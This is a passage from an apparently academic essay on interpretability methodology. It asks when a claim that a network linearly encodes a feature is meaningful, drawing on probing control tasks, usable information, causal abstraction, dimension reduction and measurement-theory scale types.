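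A more serious difficulty is that Definition 4 allows any function y. If y(x) is the activation vector h(x) itself and the loss is squared error, then setting W to the identity and b to zero gives zero loss for every model, location and input distribution. The definition is meant to make linearity claims falsifiable, but it admits this claim, which no observation could falsify. Lee and colleagues list similar targets in the survey as fitting the definition. These include the activations of sparse-autoencoder features and the embedding vector of a related object, both of which depend on numbers inside a network. Garg and colleagues require a feature's value to depend only on the input text, but this doesn't exclude h, which also depends only on the text once training has fixed the weights.

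A fixed tolerance ε also makes the claim depend on the choice of units. With squared error, measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres divides the loss by a million, so a claim that fails in metres can pass in kilometres. Stating the error relative to the target's variation fixes this, but there is no comparable fix for the choice of y. Lee and colleagues note that even a familiar label like gender can refer to the difference between "king" and "queen" or to a bias in sentences about nurses, and that features that look identical may differ.

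Definition 4 therefore requires researchers to state which feature they chose, but it gives no rule for choosing it. Two laboratories could follow the definition, one using the mine/yours labels and the other using 512 renamed activations, and both could correctly report that Othello-GPT represents their chosen feature linearly. We need a reason to prefer some features over others to explain why the first report is worth more.

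## Recoding the target and enlarging the probe

When researchers recode a target, they usually keep the probe linear, so the new result looks as strict as the old one. But we can always move a recoding out of the labels and into the probe. Suppose that

φ(z) = Wh + b

Applying φ⁻¹ to both sides gives

z = φ⁻¹(Wh + b)

and applying φ to this equation gives back the first. One equation describes a linear probe with recoded labels, and the other a nonlinear probe with the original labels. They have the same W and b and are true of the same networks.

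Suppose a weighted sum of a network's activations gives the logarithm of a city's population. A researcher could report either that the network encodes log population linearly or that a weighted sum followed by an exponential recovers the population, and both reports would describe the same finding. The results can differ only if the fit is approximate. Squared error on the logarithm then penalizes a 10 per cent miss equally for every city, while squared error on the population penalizes it far more for a large city.

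So free recoding buys a probe made of a linear projection followed by any invertible function. This is more generous than an ordinary nonlinear probe in one way, since the function can be a lookup table with no pattern in it. It is also stricter, because an invertible function never gives two different inputs the same output. An ordinary nonlinear probe can do that, and for XOR it has to. With a and c on separate axes, a probe can compute the sum s = a + c and then

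s − 2 max(0, s − 1)

which is 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2. This is a ⊕ c, but the second step merges the sums 0 and 2, so no recoding of the target can replace it. If the second step could always merge values, W could be the identity and the second step could be any decoder at all. Every decodable target would then qualify.

The mine/yours labels for Othello-GPT combine a piece's colour with whose turn it is, using an XOR. The nonlinear probe had computed this XOR in its hidden layer, and the code that prepares the labels now computes it instead. How freely researchers may recode a target is therefore closely related to an older question, how much a probe may compute, which researchers in language processing have argued about since 2019.

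### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input. This is close to the triviality objection, except that one freely chooses the probe rather than the labels.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, by having them predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe that predicted them well must have memorized which word had which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control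 task. Accuracies are in per cent and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the nonlinear probe's high score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. The nonlinear probe also often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe itself was combining separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun.

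They did not conclude that probes should always be linear. On the task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent and a simpler one 89.0. They took this as a sign that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that simple probes are better. They defined the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the target and the activations,

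I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z before one sees the activations and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss can never be lower than H(z | h). The better the probe, the closer the estimate, so a researcher should use the best one available. On this definition, there is no difference between a probe that finds a property and a probe that learns the task.

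They proved that the definition has an awkward consequence. If no two sentences have the same representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, whatever the network has learned. They called the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their own definition. Their assumption that no two sentences share a representation was plausible in 2020, and Nikolaou and colleagues' later injectivity theorem proves something very similar for many language models.

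Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how hard the ideal quantity is to estimate. They compared BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. BERT's representation determines the word, so it cannot contain less information than the word's fastText vector. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT, by as much as 4.2 per cent of the total uncertainty in Turkish. They attributed this to training probes on limited data. Even with the best probes they could train, their estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to learn.

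Pimentel and colleagues also objected to control tasks, because selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorizing, even though people learn words partly by memorizing them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) identified another problem. Accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so a control score measures the representation as well as the probe. Pimentel and colleagues still agreed that probing needs baselines, and they urged researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, though they had not attempted to do so themselves.

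### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had proposed one such definition a few months earlier, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with the example of encrypted messages. If the key can in principle be computed, the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

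They therefore fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f turns an activation vector into a probability for every possible value of the target. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average log loss in the family:

H_V(z | h) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[h](z)]

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from seeing h:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

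When the predictor family V contains every predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. When V contains linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is the variance that linear regression explains. If V is restricted, computation such as decryption can increase usable information, though no computation can increase mutual information. A network's later layers can therefore hold more usable information about a property than its input does.

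This framework gives an exact version of the trade between labels and probes. Take any f that predicts the recoded target φ(z), and let f* give each original value v the probability that f gives φ(v). The two have the same log loss on every input. If V* is the family of all such f*, then for any target with separate values

I_V(h → φ(z)) = I_{V*}(h → z)

(For a continuous target and a smooth φ, changing the scale adds the same amount to both uncertainties, so their difference stays the same.) Recoding the target therefore amounts to changing the family of probes. If V reads "mine" and the turn with separate weighted sums, V* reads both in the same way and then combines them to predict the colour.

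### Which arguments apply to recoded targets

The central premise of Pimentel and colleagues also applies here, since mutual information is the same for z and φ(z). But a linearity claim is about the form in which the information is available. If it were about the amount, recoding would be harmless and the word "linearly" would add nothing. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best probe to estimate an amount of information, and that argument does not justify choosing the most favourable labels when the claim is about form.

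The important question here is Hewitt and Liang's, whether the linear structure comes from the network or from the researcher. When the labels are recoded, some of it may come from φ. Their control also detects the extreme case, where a researcher is allowed to combine the target with enough other variables to form a complete state. The identity recoding then makes even a random property part of a perfectly linear collection. The random target passes as easily as the real one, so selectivity is zero.

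Ordinary recodings need a different control. In Othello, the mine/yours label combines a disc's colour with whose turn it is. One could instead combine colour with other bits, such as whether the last move was on the left half of the board, and train a linear probe on each combination. If many of these probes reached 99 per cent accuracy, the success of the mine/yours probe would mean little. In a network that holds only "mine" and the turn on separate axes, probes for combinations with unrelated bits should fail.

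A recoding stated before training is still less open to the charge of memorization than a flexible probe. A hidden layer adds thousands of adjustable weights, which the probe can use to memorize the training examples. The rule that turns black and white into mine and yours has no adjustable weights, and Nanda and colleagues could write it in one line. However, the person who states a recoding may have tried many others first.

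Researchers have not settled the dispute about probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses random-tag control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the way to tell a real encoding from a capable probe and omits the later criticism. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead builds on Xu and colleagues, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a target but little usable information about it. Others have measured the description length a probe needs. Each of these methods leaves the researcher to choose which probes, or which random tasks, count as a fair comparison.

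### Transforming the activations instead

The same dispute has returned over experiments in which researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect, though many had hoped such experiments would avoid it. Sutter and colleagues studied *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and tests whether the network implements it.

The test uses an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the activations into new coordinates, some of which the researcher assigns to a variable of the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second, maps the result back to activations and lets the network finish. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which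 the network and the algorithm give the same output. The alignment map is trained to make this accuracy high.

Most studies allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
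3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Their proof first chooses coordinates for the activation vectors. Since only countably many of these vectors arise from actual inputs, the coordinates can be chosen so that each one alone identifies the whole vector, and with it the value of every variable. The proof then defines the map back to activations. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, and most of these combinations never occur naturally, so the map can send them anywhere. By the third assumption, some activation vector always produces the output the algorithm requires. The map sends the combination to that vector, so the alignment map in effect contains a table of the right answers.

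An existence proof leaves open whether training would find such a map. In the first experiment, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities before comparing them. With linear maps, the network matched this algorithm less well in the third layer, and earlier work had interpreted such a decline as information about where the network kept the two variables. With nonlinear maps, the decline disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights. For another algorithm, which only copies the first list before computing the answer, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small.

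The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends just before naming the person to whom Kristi gives something. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, alignment was essentially perfect for models of every size before any training. After training, it was somewhat lower for the two smallest models, but they still matched the algorithm better than they performed the task.

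The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before then. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance and approached perfect only in the fully trained model. This seems like a reason to trust linear maps, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues shared but said they could not justify formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have been performing part of it.

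Neither experiment strictly meets the theorem's conditions, because untrained networks don't solve the task and the inputs to the equality task are real numbers, which are uncountable. The results still show that capable maps can find an algorithm where there is no good reason to think the network implements one.

Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem's perfect map is a form of extreme overfitting, and that a map learned from some inputs is not guaranteed to work on others. Their trained maps did work on new test sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A researcher can test a recoding in a similar way. A table that lists a code for each target value gives no code for a new value, but a formula such as the logarithm does, and the researcher can check whether the formula still fits.

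Transforming the activations gives more freedom than recoding the labels, because free alignment maps make linearity claims about partial targets trivial, while free recodings of the target alone do not. For example, no recoding of the single bit a ⊕ c makes it linear when a and c lie on separate axes. But an alignment map that is invertible on the four points can turn the activations (a, c) into (a ⊕ c, c), so that the bit is the first coordinate. The same method works for any decodable numerical target if there are countably many inputs and at least two activations. The first new coordinate is then the target, and the second is a number that identifies the whole activation vector.

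### The dimensions that carry a target

Statisticians encountered a similar freedom when they tried to reduce many predictors to a few weighted sums without losing information about a response. This field, sufficient dimension reduction, grew out of a method Ker-Chau Li published in 1991. Cook, Forzani and Rothman (2012) note in *Estimating sufficient reductions of the predictors in abundant high-dimensional regressions* that any invertible function of a sufficient reduction is also sufficient, so a sufficient reduction is never unique. Nearly all methods in the field avoid part of this problem by allowing only linear reductions and estimating the subspace they span.

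With activations as the predictors and the target as the response, the condition is

P(z | h) = P(z | Wh)

This means that once we know the weighted sums Wh, the rest of the activation vector adds no information about z. The rows of W then span a *dimension-reduction subspace*. Cook defined the *central subspace* as the intersection of all these subspaces, provided the intersection also meets the condition. It is then the smallest subspace that keeps all the information the activations contain about z.

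Recoding the target with an invertible function φ leaves the central subspace unchanged. φ(z) equals φ(v) exactly when z equals v, so the two events have the same probability given h, and also given Wh. Any W that meets the condition for z therefore meets it for φ(z), and vice versa, so both targets have the same subspaces and the same intersection. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) states the result for strictly monotone functions of a response, but this argument needs only that φ is one-to-one. If a recoding loses information, such as by replacing a patient's time of death with whether it came before some cutoff, the central subspace can shrink but cannot grow.

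This gives a claim that we cannot make true by freely recoding the target. The whole activation vector is always sufficient, as *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) notes for predictors in general, so the claim is informative because of how few dimensions it says are enough. If two directions out of 512 are enough for the day of the week, they are enough whether we write the day as a name, a number from 1 to 7 or a point on a circle. If the activations are the distance and duration of trips of all kinds, the average speed needs both dimensions however we recode it.

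The claim depends on keeping the projection linear. *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014) gives an example in which the response depends on X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄). A linear reduction needs four dimensions, but a nonlinear one needs only one because it can compute the whole expression first. An unrestricted alignment map could likewise compute any decodable numerical target and represent it in one dimension.

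A claim about dimensions is also weaker than the claim that some φ makes the target linear. If φ(z) = Wh + b, then z is a function of Wh, so the rows of W span a dimension-reduction subspace. The converse fails because the function from Wh to z may map different values of Wh to the same z. For example, the two directions for a and c carry everything about a ⊕ c, even if the other 510 dimensions hold unrelated information, but no φ makes a ⊕ c linear. Finding that a network keeps a target in a small subspace therefore does not show that a linear probe can read it there.

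### Finite inputs and a little noise

XOR also shows a weakness in the dimension claim itself. The sum a + c determines a ⊕ c exactly, and so does the difference a − c, so either direction is enough on its own. The lines spanned by these directions share only the zero vector, which carries no information about a ⊕ c, so no central subspace exists. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) shows that this can't happen when the possible values of the predictors form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The four input points of XOR don't form a convex set, and neither do the activation vectors of a language model on finitely many prompts.

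For such a model, the exact claim about dimensions is itself trivial. Two activation vectors get the same weighted sum only if the weights are perpendicular to their difference. Finitely many vectors have finitely many differences, and randomly chosen weights are almost surely perpendicular to none of them, so every vector gets its own value. That single number identifies the prompt and therefore determines every property of the prompt. For the four corners, a + 2c is enough, since it takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

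These reductions are fragile, because they store information in tiny differences between values, and a small amount of noise destroys them. Put the four equally likely corners at (±1, ±1), and add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each activation. Every point in the plane is now possible, so the convexity condition holds. Let x be 1 when the two signs differ. A short calculation gives

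P(x = 1 | h) = ½ [1 − tanh(h₁/σ²) tanh(h₂/σ²)]

XOR depends on both activations, and no single weighted sum of them determines it, so its central subspace is the whole plane, and recoding x cannot reduce it to a line. A similar test for a real network could require a probe of limited size to do nearly as well on held-out inputs when given a few weighted sums of the activations as when given the full activation vector. A random direction would usually fail this test even if it gave every prompt a different value.

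The test must also cover more than the target's mean, which is all that a probe trained with squared error estimates. Recoding the target can change which directions affect its mean. For example, if z = h₁ + h₂ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, the mean of z depends only on h₁. The mean of z³ is h₁³ + 3h₁h₂², which depends on both h₁ and h₂, although cubing loses no information. *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators* (2012) combines the directions found for many functions of the target, which together can recover the central subspace.

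With noise, we can tell the two labellings of the Othello square apart by the number of dimensions each needs. If "mine" and the turn are independent and lie on separate axes, "mine" needs one dimension and the disc's colour needs two. In a network with colour and turn on the axes, these counts are reversed. Renaming black and white cannot change either count. But the pairs (colour, turn) and (mine, turn) each need the same two dimensions in both networks, so a researcher who makes the claim only about a whole pair cannot tell the networks apart.

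## Which recodings leave a linearity claim unchanged

A claim about "mine" alone and a claim about the pair (mine, turn) differ in how much recoding they allow. This difference suggests a remedy for the triviality objection. Researchers could decide in advance which recodings of a target change only its notation, then make only claims that are true in every permitted notation. Measurement theory has a similar rule for quantities such as temperature and hardness, and it applies equally well to probe targets.

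### Scale types and meaningful statements

When the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C, the number doubles in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where it goes from 50 to 68. Neither scale is more correct, so "twice as hot" depends on the choice of scale. But the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C on both scales, since each is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens used such changes of scale to classify measurements. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), he argued that if two numerical representations are equally legitimate, like inches and centimetres, one should use only statistics that do not change between them. He defined four types of scale by the transformations that turn one legitimate representation into another. A nominal scale, such as a list of names, permits any one-to-one replacement. An ordinal scale,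 such as the hardness of minerals, permits any increasing function. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, permits changes of unit and zero point. A ratio scale, such as length, permits only changes of unit.

Patrick Suppes applied the same test to statements in general. In *Measurement empirical meaningfulness and three valued logic*, he held that a statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value does not change under the appropriate transformations. A statement that is false on every permitted scale still passes this test. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a survey he wrote with Joseph Zinnes, has a section on the problem of meaningfulness.

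In the 1980s, R. Duncan Luce and Louis Narens reported that, for quantities on a continuum where no value is special, the only possible types of scale are essentially ordinal, interval, ratio and one between interval and ratio. There is therefore no obvious middle option between allowing only changes of unit and zero and allowing every increasing function.

### What survives each class of recoding

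Suppose that φ(z) = Wh + b. Changing the units and zero points of the coordinates, or mixing them linearly, replaces φ(z) with Aφ(z) + c for some invertible matrix A. Such a recoding is called affine. The new target satisfies

Aφ(z) + c = (AW)h + (Ab + c)

so it is linear too. No other recoding is safe for a numerical target that varies continuously. To see this, take a network with a single activation that equals the target, and let ψ be a recoding. If ψ(h) is also linear in h, then ψ(h) = ah + c, which makes ψ affine. "This target is linearly encoded" is therefore meaningful in Suppes's sense only if the target has at least an interval scale.

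A linearity claim about names can be made independent of their numerical coding, but this takes a stronger claim about the activations. If each of n names has its own one-hot feature xᵢ, then a numerical coding that assigns cᵢ to name i equals c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. So if all the one-hot features are exactly linear in the activations, every numerical coding of the names is too. This requires the activations to have at least n − 1 dimensions.

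One can also make a claim invariant by weakening it. "The target is linear in *some* permitted parameterization" has the same truth value whichever permitted parameterization one starts from. What it amounts to depends on the permitted class:

| Permitted recodings | What remains of the linearity claim |
|---|---|
| Any one-to-one recoding of a complete state | The state is decodable |
| Continuous recodings with a continuous inverse | A linear projection of the activations is a bent or stretched copy of the set of target values, with the same dimension and the same number of connected pieces |
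| Increasing recodings of a single number | A weighted sum of the activations gives the target's order |
| Affine recodings | The target is linear |

In the first row, the claim is both meaningful and trivial, because it holds for every decodable complete state. So invariance alone does not answer the objection.

Allowing only continuous recodings excludes those that tear a set apart or turn a plane into a line, but it can still permit the recoding that renames the activations as the target. For example, if a network takes images with pixel values between 0 and 1, its activations are normally a continuous function of the pixels. If different images always give different activations, the inverse is also continuous, by a standard theorem about closed and bounded sets, so the renaming is permitted. For a language model with finitely many prompts, continuity excludes nothing, because the prompts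 are isolated points and every function on isolated points is continuous.

Requiring recodings to be continuous does restrict them when a partial target varies over an interval and the recoded target must still be a single number. A continuous one-to-one function from an interval to the line is either increasing throughout or decreasing throughout, so the only continuous recodings here are the ordinal ones and their reversals.

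### A direction that carries log n

The gap between an ordinal and an interval claim can be large in practice. Suppose that a network processes the numbers from 1 to 100, and that one direction in its activations carries exactly log n and the others carry nothing about n. A linear probe for log n has an R² of 1, meaning that it explains all the variance of the target. A linear probe for n itself does worse. With natural logarithms, the squared deviations of n from its mean add up to 83,325, those of log n to 85.27, and the products of the two deviations to 2,387.9. Therefore

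R² = 2,387.9² / (83,325 × 85.27) ≈ 0.80

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because changing it only multiplies log n by a constant. For the numbers from 1 to 10, the squared correlation between n and log n is 0.91, and it falls towards 0.75 as the range grows.

The direction in this network carries log n without noise, so when a linear fit to n gives an R² of 0.80, the unexplained 20 per cent of the variance comes entirely from the choice of scale. A researcher might mistake it for noise and report a fairly good linear encoding of n. More data would not raise the score, but a plot of the errors would show a smooth curve rather than a scatter. If the direction carried exactly n instead, the R² for log n would also be 0.80, so one moderately high score cannot settle which scale the network uses. A rank correlation would be perfect for both scales, because it depends only on order.

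### Do numbers have a privileged scale?

Which scale suits whole numbers depends on what one does with them, even though counting has no arbitrary unit or zero. Among continuous functions of positive numbers, only multiples of n preserve addition, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and only multiples of log n turn multiplication into addition, so that f(ab) = f(a) + f(b). A circle is more suitable for remainders, such as the last digit, because 0 follows 9. Probabilities and log-odds present a similar choice. Which scale a language model uses is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have reported evidence for all of these.

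The most recent direct comparison of the linear and logarithmic scales is in *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models that process images and text miscount objects. The researchers gave the language part of seven such models the sentence "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100 and recorded the activations at the twelfth layer. They found the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and measured how well n and log n each explained the numbers' positions along it. The last column of the table shows the linear R² we would expect if the component carried log n plus deviations unrelated to n, which is 0.80 times the logarithmic R².

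| Language model | R² for log n | R² for n | R² for n expected from log n alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CLIP's text model | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The first four models belong to the systems that counted best. A logarithmic code accounts for all their scores of 0.70 to 0.76 for n, which would look respectable in isolation. CLIP's text model is the only one that fits n better than log n, though it fits neither well. Principal components are computed without labels, so the researchers could not have biased the direction towards a favoured scale. But this component accounts for only 27 to 39 per cent of the variance in the four best models, so other directions may encode the numbers differently.

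The results are less clear for numbers in ordinary text. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) labelled numbers from web pages by the whole part of their base-10 logarithm, which is 0 for numbers below 10, 1 for those below 100, and so on. Linear probes for this label reached a test R² of 0.54 to 0.69 in three models. But the average activations for the different labels did not form an ordered line, and it took four or five principal components to cover 90 per cent of their variation. Since Bassi and Tomar used only a logarithmic label, their scores do not show whether probes for the number itself would have scored lower.

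*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared distances between activations instead of training a probe for each scale. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five different sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 100 and 200. At the layers of Llama-3-8B where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, differences in log n explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in the distances, while differences in n explained 14 to 32 per cent. The logarithmic scale also fit better at all 16 later layers in both Llama and Mistral. Cacioli registered this test before collecting the data, which answers the worry that he tried many scales and kept the best. He concedes, however, that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar results,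 so his evidence counts against equal spacing but does not specifically support the logarithm.

Cacioli also trained a probe for log n. It fitted perfectly at every layer, but with 4,096 activations and only 26 numbers, it would have fitted any target. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, avoided this problem by testing their probes on held-out numbers. In Mistral-7B, a linear probe for log₂ n had an R² above 0.998 on artificial questions that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, but R² dropped to 0.51 on scientific papers. Probes trained on one notation and tested on the other reached only 0.56 and 0.34, so a logarithmic scale that fits well in one notation may lie along a different direction in another.

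### Helices and remainders

Other researchers have found that numbers wind around. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, summarizes work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers on a helix and use it for addition. The simplest helix gives each number n three coordinates:

(n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The helix's first coordinate grows steadily with n, while the other two go round a circle once every T numbers. With T = 10, all numbers that end in 7 have the same angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models construct the helix for a + b by manipulating the helices for a and b. These coordinates suit addition because the first coordinate and the angle for a + b are each the sum of those for a and b.

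A helix is no evidence against linearity in n, because a weighted sum can read n from the helix's first coordinate and ignore the other two. A circle alone would not allow this, because numbers one period T apart would fall on the same point. Recoding n as the helix's three coordinates is also a continuous recoding, from a line to a curve in space. It makes the whole helix linear in the recoded target, but that target has three coordinates instead of one.

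The periodic part needs separate testing. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for repeating patterns in the vectors that models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. They found strong patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including simple word embeddings, and also in how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained linear probes to classify a number's remainder after division by T. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes on a transformer scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. Probes on an LSTM (an older type of network) trained on the same data stayed at chance, although the LSTM's period-10 pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

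A periodic pattern is provably necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder after division by T. Any number n can be written as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the completed blocks of T numbers. If n is represented by the single value Ar + Bm, the term Ar produces the periodic pattern however large B is. But as B grows, numbers with different remainders interleave along the line, and a linear classifier's accuracy falls towards chance. Relabelling the remainders can't remove the spread caused by the nuisance variable m.

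A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on building the right shape into it, as two papers illustrate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) finds that digits are arranged in a circle in the deeper layers of a Gemma model. On three-digit arithmetic, linear probes did poorly, while other probes recovered the model's answers with high accuracy. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like patterns in the number embeddings of models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series. Its probes, including a linear classifier with sine waves built in, recover the integers from 0 to 999 almost without error.

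These findings conflict less than the labels "linear", "logarithmic" and "circular" suggest. Some concern a number's size and others its last digit, and a network can encode both. It can also encode n along one direction and log n along another, in which case both linearity claims are true. The claims conflict only when they are about the same direction, or about a subspace too small to hold both. Cacioli suggests that the findings also disagree because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, so linear probes for n can succeed even when the overall spacing is logarithmic. On present evidence, large numbers are usually compressed in the dominant direction, but this does not make log n the only admissible target.

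### Days of the week

The circle of weekdays is a good test for the continuity rule. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found this circle in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

If the target is a continuous position on a circle, such as the time on a clock face, no continuous recoding makes a one-dimensional linear encoding possible, because any continuous map from the circle to a line gives two positions the same number. To see why, let f(θ) be the number assigned to the angle θ, and let g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + π) be the difference between opposite points. Adding half a turn swaps the two points, so g(θ + π) = −g(θ). A continuous function that changes sign must be zero somewhere, and at that angle two opposite points share a number.

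But we can number the seven days 1 to 7. This recoding is one-to-one, and it is continuous because there are no points between the seven names. If the days are treated only as names, a linear probe can also identify every day correctly by picking the largest of seven weighted sums, because a straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six.

The circle matters only if the target includes which days are adjacent. The week has seven pairs of consecutive days, counting Sunday and Monday, but seven points in a row have only six neighbouring pairs, so no numbering can keep all consecutive days next to each other.

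Suppes's criterion gives a more precise reason to prefer the circle. Some calendars start the week on Sunday and others on Monday, and the choice is arbitrary. Switching from Sunday to Monday turns the numbers 1 to 7 into 7, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which is not an affine recoding. "The number of the day is linearly encoded" can therefore be true for one calendar and false for the other. With the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), changing the first day only rotates the circle. A rotation is affine, so the claim that these coordinates are linearly encoded is true for both calendars or for neither.

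We could also move two sevenths or three sevenths of the way round the circle each day, instead of one seventh. These codes still give every day its own point and only rotate when the first day changes, but they do not put consecutive days side by side. If we require that too, only the familiar circle remains, up to its direction. We can therefore justify the recoding used earlier for the weekdays from the structure of the week, without looking at the activations.

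Whether the days of the week still count against the strong linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. They do if each feature must be a single direction. But Yao and colleagues point out that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. They describe the feature as a plane, and invertible linear maps send planes to planes just as they send lines to lines.

### Rings that carry position

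Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector, are a harder case. Lee and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found that the GRU, a type of recurrent network, can encode a token's position concentrically, which means in the length of the vector rather than its direction.

In a toy example, two tokens have opposite directions, u and −u. At position t, the activation vector is rₜu for the first token and −rₜu for the second, where the radius rₜ grows with t. One can decode the position perfectly from the vector's length, and later positions have longer vectors.

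Yet no weighted sum gives the position. A sum that ignored the token would have to give rₜu and −rₜu the same value, which is possible only if u contributes nothing, and then every position would get the same value too. Replacing t with its logarithm, its square or an arbitrary code doesn't change this, so this is a counterexample to linearity even when the target can be recoded freely by itself. The ordinal claim fails too, although the lengths preserve the order.

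Whether a recoding can make position linear depends on how the token directions are arranged. If they are linearly independent, which is quite possible with few tokens and many activations, some set of weights gives exactly 1 on each of them. The same weights give rₜ at position t, whatever the token, so position becomes exactly linear once we recode t as rₜ. Researchers who find rings would therefore have to check whether the tokens surround the origin before concluding that no recoding works. For the pair of token and position, the identity recoding works in either arrangement.

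### Equivalence groups for activations

Yao and colleagues apply a closely related idea to the other side of the equation. They argue that "linear representation" covers a family of claims, and that each claim should name its equivalence group, the set of transformations of the activations that count as changes of description. They concentrate on three groups, each contained in the one before:

- The affine group contains all maps h ↦ Ah + t with A invertible. These preserve straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces, but can change angles and lengths.
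- The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of scale. These also preserve angles, and with them the cosine similarity between directions.
- The isometry group leaves out changes of scale, so it preserves distances as well.

A linearity claim survives the whole affine group. If h′ = Ah + t, then z = Wh + b becomes

z = WA⁻¹h′ + (b − WA⁻¹t)

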